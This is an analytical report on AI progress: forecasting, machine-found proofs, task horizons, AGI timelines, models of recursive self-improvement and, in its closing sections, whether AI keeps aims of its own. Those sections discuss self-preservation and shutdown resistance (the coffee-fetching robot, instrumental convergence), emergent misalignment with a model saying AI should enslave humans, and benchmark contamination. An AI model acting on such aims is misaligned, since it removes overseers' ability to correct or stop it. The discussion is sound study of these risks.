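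Hundreds of entrants in a forecasting tournament answered questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Those whose estimates were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The result may mean that most of the skill now comes from language models that anyone can use. It may also mean that luck matters a lot in a single tournament.

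The win doesn't refute the prediction, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and didn't work in teams. The questions covered oil prices and disease as well as geopolitics, and all had answers within four months.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, allows a better comparison of AI and human forecasters. In July the institute found that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier contests. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that the two are now statistically indistinguishable and that the tournament successes are more like exhibition results.

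A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and with their view that the best human teams have little room left to improve. If they are right, AI's scores should level off near those of the best teams. The prediction will have failed if AI's scores keep rising well past that level over the next year or two.

Betting markets are another test, but a noisy one. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the tournament, gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that is weaker evidence, because when a great many people bet, a few will get rich whatever method they use.

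AI forecasters are much faster and cheaper than human ones, even if they are no more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A government that wants a thousand forecasts a week could get them only from AI. AI can also use foreign-language sources, as Preseen's agent did when it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. In practice, AI may already outperform people in ways that accuracy scores don't measure.

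AI seems weaker on questions of the form "If we did this, what would happen?" According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI is still behind the top superforecasters. Governments need answers to these "if we did this" questions more than other forecasts, because they have to choose between policies.

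### Mathematics

AI has progressed most dramatically in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. Epoch had corrected many faulty problems between the two results and reduced the set to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

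Test problems have answers that somebody already knows, but since September, AI systems have also proved results that mathematicians had sought for generations.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The flow is a swirl that spirals inwards and stretches, moving faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. The proof relies on a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows, but it doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without such a force.

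OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the result. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean version gave mathematicians confidence in the theorem.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but warn that this may not verify the written proof, because the code may not follow the same argument. Their example is a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factored form equals −1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to put this proof into Lean, it produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed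 the theorem without confirming the user's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work, including a step where the paper's estimate is stronger than the one the corresponding code proves. They claim only that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, not that it is wrong.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

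The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof goes far beyond the partial result Anthropic had reported earlier. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

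Lean can confirm that code proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, so specialists had to check both. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced full confidence in the proof. Experts had already vetted the standard Lean version of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

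Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately checked the proof, including by compiling all 175,187 modules of the code, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. Reports that the proof is unverified, such as the Common Dreams article about Wang's post, are therefore out of date.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved in late November. That is little evidence about whether the proof is right. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. People may also need years to understand the proof. The mathematician James Maynard points out that establishing a theorem isn't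 the same as explaining why it is true, and Alpöge admits that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

People contributed to these results. Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar but simpler statement, and OpenAI's staff selected the problems and passed useful ideas between groups of agents. But Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and generations of mathematicians had failed without such help. In mathematics, as in chess, AI can now do what the best people could not. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires comparable ability at virtually every task that people care about.

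### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, uses a broader measure. It gives models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with the time that skilled people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's figures rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% but hardly affected the trend.

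METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model completes even the hardest tasks, METR can only guess how much more it could do.

The horizon is also shorter when people need greater reliability. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was also growing quickly, doubling every 4.2 months.

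How useful a model is at a given success rate depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and she can check an AI's attempt in one. If half the attempts fail and she then has to do the job herself, she spends five hours on average (1 + 8/2), so AI saves her three. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine, an hour more than without AI. With an 80% success rate, the averages fall to 2.6 and 6.6 hours, and AI saves her time in both cases. Lean is valuable because it checks proofs with almost no human effort, even when they are far too long for anyone to read.

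### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, tests whether a system can cope with something new. Each environment is like a video game without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

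On September 3, the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with the standard software it uses for every company's models. The model scored 99.9% with software that includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game, which is a little like letting someone take notes.

The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, while the higher one better indicates what a customer could achieve with the right software. Both are very large improvements in six months. But the 37-point gap shows how much a claim that AI has or hasn't matched people can depend on the set-up. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

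### From tests to open-ended work

High scores may not carry over to work in which nobody has stated the question precisely or knows how to recognise a good answer. An AI could be excellent at answering forecasting-contest questions, such as whether a dock strike will end by June 30, without being much help to a minister who has to decide what to do about the strike. The minister may first have to realise that the date matters less than whether hospitals will run out of supplies.

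There is good reason to expect such a gap, because companies train models on tasks whose results they can score. Models should therefore improve fastest at those tasks, which make up most of the benchmarks. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, which a computer could check, but they did badly at the work that needed judgment, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. These two cases fit the expectation but can't establish a rule.

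Benchmarks can understate or overstate AI abilities. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. At least 59.4% of these problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowered models' scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems, which inflated their scores.

The gap between AI's performance on tests and on open-ended work may not last. AI beat world-champion debaters in conversations about politics, which have no answer key. Companies can also pay experts to grade work that a program can't score, and then train models on the grades.

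### Dates for AGI

Forecasters give very different dates for AGI, partly because they define it differently. The table gives the median date in each forecast, which is when the forecasters think there is a 50% chance that the system will have arrived. The AI Futures dates are the medians that Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave in 2025, and the other forecasts were made in 2026.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
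|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes several tests, including a conversation test, a maths exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures, strong AGI | AI that does virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot | October 2032 |
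| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates are earlier than they would be without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

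Different definitions explain the four years between Metaculus's two dates, but not the gap between AI Futures and the institute's experts. Strong AGI is at least as demanding a standard as the institute's, yet Kokotajlo expects it 20 years earlier. He and the experts must therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about how soon AI that succeeds on tests will succeed at whole jobs.

The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to bring the later dates forward, but by less than the benchmarks alone would suggest, because an occupation includes many tasks that no benchmark measures. Even the institute's experts probably expect AI to reach the institute's standard sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do, since those two think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs until at least 2075.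 A system that reached the standard might still fall well short of superintelligence, because it could be better than 90% of accountants without being far better than all of them.

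## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Kokotajlo expects strong AGI decades before Narayanan and Kapoor do, partly because he thinks AI will take over the research that improves AI. They concede that recursive self-improvement would make their own view more likely to fail. The dispute goes back to the argument that Good made in the 1960s, which has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
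2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
4. **Each improvement makes the next one easier to reach.**
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends mainly on the premise in bold, which Good left unstated. The step before it is fairly safe. Strictly, the first two premises show only that the machine would be better than people at designing machines. But people designed this machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it, unless it is already as good as a machine can be.

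It is much less obvious that each improvement makes the next one easier, in the sense of quicker to achieve. If each improvement took twice as long as the one before, machines could improve forever without anything like an explosion. The gains could also shrink. If the second machine were 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third and so on, no machine in the series would be 25% better than the first.

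Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it may not, because ideas can become harder to find and AI may depend on things it can't supply itself, such as chips. They also separate two claims that people often treat as one: that AI can do all AI research as well as people do, at the same cost, and that progress will keep accelerating. The first could be true without the second.

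### A model of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, turn the fourth premise into something researchers can estimate. They assume that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so only software improves.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes four, twice as many as the first doubling, they need two months, and progress continues at the same pace.

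More generally, suppose that software quality grows as total research effort to the power r. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers do twice as much work per month after each doubling, so the next takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Result |
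|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress slows quickly |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.4 | 12, 9.8, 8.1, 6.6 | All later doublings fit within 67 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | All later doublings fit within 41 months |

Even when r is 2, each doubling takes about 41% more work than the last. The fourth premise can therefore be true even though ideas get harder to find, as long as the researchers improve faster than the work gets harder.

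Eth and Davidson don't expect infinitely many doublings in 41 months, which is what the bottom row implies if taken literally. They think r must eventually fall to zero because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, but they see no reason why that limit should be just above human level.

Progress can also be fast for a while even as it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times as good in 300 days.

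### How long one round takes

In the model, AI researchers benefit from an improvement the moment they make it. In practice, they have to design a change, test it and often train a new AI model before they can start the next round. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper the research group Forethought published in August 2026. He calls the length of one round the generation time.

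If each round of improvement adds a finite amount to AI's ability, that ability can rise without limit before a given date only if AI completes infinitely many rounds by then. This is impossible if every round takes at least three months, because there are then at most four rounds a year. Runaway growth in this sense therefore requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, quickly enough that the total time is finite. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would take one year in total, but the total for rounds of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would grow without limit.

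Ord proves that the size of the gains matters surprisingly little. Runaway growth requires the rounds of improvement to get short fast enough, however large the gains are. If the rounds do, even small, shrinking gains can produce it, as long as they add up without limit.

A three-month minimum would change the bottom row of the table considerably. If each round produced one doubling, the first five doublings would still take about 34 months, but every later one would take three months instead of less and less time. By month 41, software would be about 128 times as good as at the start, rather than infinitely good, and would still be improving sixteenfold a year.

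Each round of improvement seems very likely to take some minimum amount of time. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines can take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects repeated rewrites to stop producing gains soon if the model itself doesn't change.

Eth and Davidson reply that AI could shorten training too. If AI made training 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Their conclusion is compatible with Ord's proof if "explosion" means several years of progress in a few months, which doesn't require infinitely many rounds.

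Ord warns against taking his result as reassurance. Even if the speed-up stopped growing once AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year. According to the summary of a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion but considers one a credible possibility.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

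The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas usually become harder to find. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, maintaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Even with this steep decline in what each researcher achieves, progress would have accelerated if chips had been able to do all the work of developing and making their successors. Research increased eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while chips went through about twenty doublings in the same period, so r was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson give similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI, though they say these may be somewhat too high.

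In other fields, r seems much lower. The estimate that doubling research raises US productivity by about 25% corresponds to an r of only 0.32. Thorstad is right that nobody should take accelerating progress for granted, but his argument is inconclusive without a figure for AI software.

Estimates of r vary widely. Epoch estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Eth and Davidson adjust upward for improvements that these studies leave out, such as new abilities, basing much of the adjustment on judgment, and their best guess is 1 to 4.

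Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains 100 points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Ord uses this example to show how much a claim about the speed of progress can depend on the choice of measure. The example weakens Thorstad's point about chess, but it doesn't show which scale is right for intelligence.

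### Chips and experiments

All these estimates come from periods when researchers' computing power grew every year. AI research needs a lot of computing power because people can rarely tell whether an idea works without trying it. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If a company replaced 1,000 researchers with a million AI researchers but bought no more chips, each AI would have at most a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as each human had.

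However, better software lets experiments use less computing power. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about a 700th as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Many AI researchers could also check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

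These replies are good but may not be enough. Some methods work only in very large models, so researchers may have found easy improvements each time more chips let them train larger models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the number of chips stayed the same, researchers would lose that source of easy improvements.

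Eth and Davidson lower their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason. That range covers every row of the table, from a rapid slowdown to an explosion, so the model can't yet be used to predict which will happen. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and a colleague guess that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

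Progress could also speed up and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two stages of 50 days each, and that AI can speed up only the second. However fast the second stage becomes, training still takes at least 50 days, so the overall speed can at most double. A company that looked only at the first few months might mistake this for the start of an explosion.

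Better evidence would help more than more argument about these models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for targeted experiments because the existing data are weak. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see which matters more. That would be expensive, but a company could run a cheaper version by varying how much AI labour each team gets.

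### Getting better at what can be measured

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that even if the loop works and AI becomes extraordinarily good at AI research, this wouldn't quickly produce a general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

His premise is that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusually easy to practise because the internet contains huge amounts of code and a computer can run it. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Learning to negotiate from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help if the relevant data didn't exist.

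Reed thinks simulations wouldn't solve this, because AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether success in the simulation was real. Even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. In business, the information may not exist until customers have seen a product and decided whether to buy it. Reed compares this to a twelve-hour board game for which he spends weeks planning a strategy, only for the other players' moves to make it useless within minutes.

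His argument explains why AI could surpass mathematicians long before it could run a company. Cunningham and colleagues' model makes the same distinction between narrow abilities that improve algorithms and broad abilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities need to improve for the loop to continue, so AI research could accelerate while most of the economy hardly changed.

But people also enter unfamiliar jobs without having practised them, and learn as they go. AI researchers might develop a system that does this better than people. Reed doubts that they could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. However, developers can test how well a system learns something new without deploying it in the economy. ARC-AGI-3 does this with unfamiliar games, and AI's scores on it have risen very quickly. Games are much simpler than companies,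 so this doesn't refute Reed, but it suggests that his isolated researchers would have more ways to test learning methods than he thinks.

Reed's conclusion is also less comforting than it sounds. AI companies already have many customers and may be able to learn from their work, so they aren't isolated. An AI could also be dangerous without being good at everything. Hacking is one of the skills that a loop inside a data centre could improve, because a computer can check whether an attempt to break into a system has worked.

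### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor think the decisive limits, such as slow drug trials and regulation, lie outside the AI system. This is a strong objection to the idea that an intelligence explosion would transform the economy within months.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the explosion itself because, as Alexander argued, AI companies can adopt AI much faster than hospitals can. Slow adoption elsewhere could still weaken a second feedback loop, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. However, AI companies currently finance much of their spending with investors' money, so they don't have to wait for customers.

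### What AI companies report

Newport dismissed appeals to self-improvement as science fiction, but AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

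These two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. A rapid rise in AI's share of the work could have little visible effect until quite late, as in the growth models with weak links.

On September 6, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is a substantial ability, but a system that needs help so often is far from replacing the research staff. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

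There is less independent evidence. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two questions from unpublished machine learning research, a direct test of whether AI can do AI research. The original researchers rejected the agents' results on both questions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one company's model.

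Tests by the companies show a similar division. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complex debugging. Optimisation has an obvious score, while debugging may first require working out what has gone wrong.

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers also vary. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while staff at Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the programmers' mistake is a reason not to rely on self-reports.

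Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This doesn't mean research was eight times as fast, for the same reason that more code hasn't led to a comparable increase in software releases.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or more computing power for training. They multiply three numbers: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI's abilities, and how strongly those abilities respond to better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

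They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

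They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents launched. On these numbers, the feedback loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain an acceleration. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. Another estimate the paper cites is ten times, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% and mean the loop is already strong enough. On the other hand, research effort may be growing much faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If its research effort is growing faster than assumed, the company is putting more effort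 into each improvement, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

An estimate well above the threshold wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun. Ord points out that what happens later depends on returns to research that nobody has yet observed, and on how short each round can become. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish their spending on running AI for research, for which they found no public data.

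## Whether AI stays a tool or acts on aims of its own

An AI that did all of a company's research and improved every month would still be a tool if it worked only on what its owners asked for and stopped when they told it to. A much less capable AI would be more like a rival species if it had lasting aims that nobody had given it and kept pursuing them when people wanted it to stop. It would compete with people for computing power, money and influence, whether or not it met any biological definition of life.

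A chess program has an aim in a minimal sense, since it picks moves that make winning more likely. But a programmer chose that aim, and it ends with the game. Here, an AI has an aim of its own if the aim guides its behaviour across many different tasks and no developer or user chose it. The AI doesn't have to be conscious. An agent is harder to classify if it pursues a goal someone gave it, but in ways nobody would have approved.

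### From "digital species" to "silicon species"

Some people think that whether AI stays a tool or acts on aims of its own depends on what companies decide to build. Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is the most prominent of them. In a TED talk in April 2024, he said people should think of AI as "something like a new digital species". He asked the audience not to take this too literally, and predicted that AI systems would become people's companions.

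By the following year he was more worried about companions that seemed too much like people. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he warned that people might come to believe so strongly in AI's consciousness that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted companies to build AI "for people, not to be people". That November, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team led by him, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the team's goal as extremely advanced AI that always serves people.

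In September 2026 he used the word "species" for something companies must avoid creating. He told the BBC that if companies build systems that can act autonomously, set their own goals, earn money, own assets and run businesses, they will in effect be seeding a new silicon species that competes with people for resources. He thought this could happen no matter how carefully developers designed the systems to care about humanity. The next day he told CNBC that AI must stay "subordinate to our interests", according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*.

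Suleyman's warning is conditional, so it is consistent with his belief that today's AI is hollow inside. It is also more specific than most talk of a new species, because people can check whether AI systems own assets or set their own goals. Several of his conditions depend on law as much as on engineering. For example, a court can refuse to recognise a program as the owner of a bank account. A person could still open the account and do whatever the program advised, but the authorities could hold that person responsible.

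### Microsoft's draft rules

Microsoft AI has published a draft code of conduct for its models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not start goals of their own, expand their access, hide their actions from human auditors or keep working after their authorisation expires. Customers can adjust a model's behaviour but can't override these rules. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task it can't finish without breaking a rule.

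The draft describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but the company hasn't trained any model on it and plans to use a revised version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and concedes that written objectives can't guarantee how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Microsoft also says it would give up some capability or autonomy to keep its models under control, which will be hard to do if customers prefer a rival's more autonomous model.

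### Why Anthropic gives Claude values

Suleyman's main target is Anthropic. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for its model Claude, a long document used in training that describes the character and values it hopes Claude will have. In June Suleyman called Anthropic's speculation about whether Claude might be conscious "really, really dangerous", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026). Three months later he set out his objections at length in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026).

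Anthropic didn't respond to several news organisations that asked about the essay, but it explains its reasons in the constitution. The company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and a model may learn the wrong lesson from them. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone mentioned their feelings, even when this wasn't useful, Claude might learn that it was the kind of AI that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it's talking to.

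In the constitution, Anthropic also considers an AI that has no values of its own and only does what it is told. Anthropic accepts that such an AI might be less likely to resist its developers on principle. But if it stopped obeying, because of a flaw in its training or a clever user, it would have no other reason to behave well. Anthropic adds that people have long experience with minds that have human-like values and almost none with other kinds.

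Research on how models generalise gives some support to this reasoning. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. It then gave harmful answers to many questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Narrow training can therefore affect a model's behaviour much more broadly than its developers intended. But the finding also supports Suleyman, because a model that learns it may have interests could generalise from that too, for example by protecting them.

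The two companies disagree less about control than Suleyman's essay implies. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when this conflicts with Claude's own ethical judgment. Claude may object openly or decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction or shutdown. Microsoft wants obedience without an inner character, while Anthropic wants Claude to have a good character and also accept correction. Anthropic admits that its compromise carries some of the risks of both extremes.

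Suleyman told the BBC that he thinks Anthropic's approach is wrong but that people should test it empirically. A company could test it by training two copies of the same model, one on documents that leave its moral status open and the other on documents that say it has none. Researchers could then compare how often each copy resisted shutdown or exceeded its instructions. Comparing Claude with Microsoft's future models would be less informative, because those models will differ from Claude in many other ways.

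### The dispute over consciousness

Suleyman's essay makes three objections to the constitution, one of which is that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a text that treats its consciousness as an open question, Claude then expresses uncertainty about whether it is conscious, and people take this as a sign that it might be. He is right that such statements are very weak evidence. Anthropic agrees, and says in the constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence, because they could come from Claude's training data.

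The same objection applies to Microsoft. Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* quotes Suleyman as writing that there is "no neutral self-expression" of what an AI is. If he is right, a Microsoft model's denial that it is conscious would not be evidence either way if the model had learned that denial in training. The LessWrong post *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI post* also objects on safety grounds that developers would urgently need to know if an AI began to argue seriously and persistently that it was conscious, and that training it to keep quiet could hide the warning.

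Suleyman also objects that Anthropic teaches Claude to imitate a person. Mint's *Why AI developers should not create systems trained to claim human attributes* quotes the constitution's hope that Claude will come to hold values that it "feels are truly its own". When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and set up a blog for it. Suleyman worries that users and employees will take such behaviour for evidence of a mind. His worry has a basis in recent events. *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike* (Metz, 2026) reports that agents, typically based on Anthropic's models, have been emailing sympathetic philosophers to discuss the agents' own consciousness.

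His third objection is that consciousness probably needs a living body. He draws partly on Seth's argument and points out that language models have no drive to stay alive or keep their bodies stable. Colin Allen, who studies cognition in animals and machines, told Metz that AI can probably become only so humanlike without a nervous system and the biochemistry of emotion. These are serious reasons to doubt that Claude feels anything, but they don't justify Suleyman's certainty that AIs "are not conscious", since he also accepts that the science is unsettled.

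Even if Suleyman were right about consciousness, we would still know little about whether AI will stay a tool. A conscious AI might be content to do what people ask, and an AI with no experiences could still pursue a goal relentlessly. He worries that an AI that believes it has rights will be harder to control, which could be true even if the belief is wrong. But AI could also become hard to control without that belief.

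### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence, where "instrumental" means that the AI wants these things as a means to its other goals.

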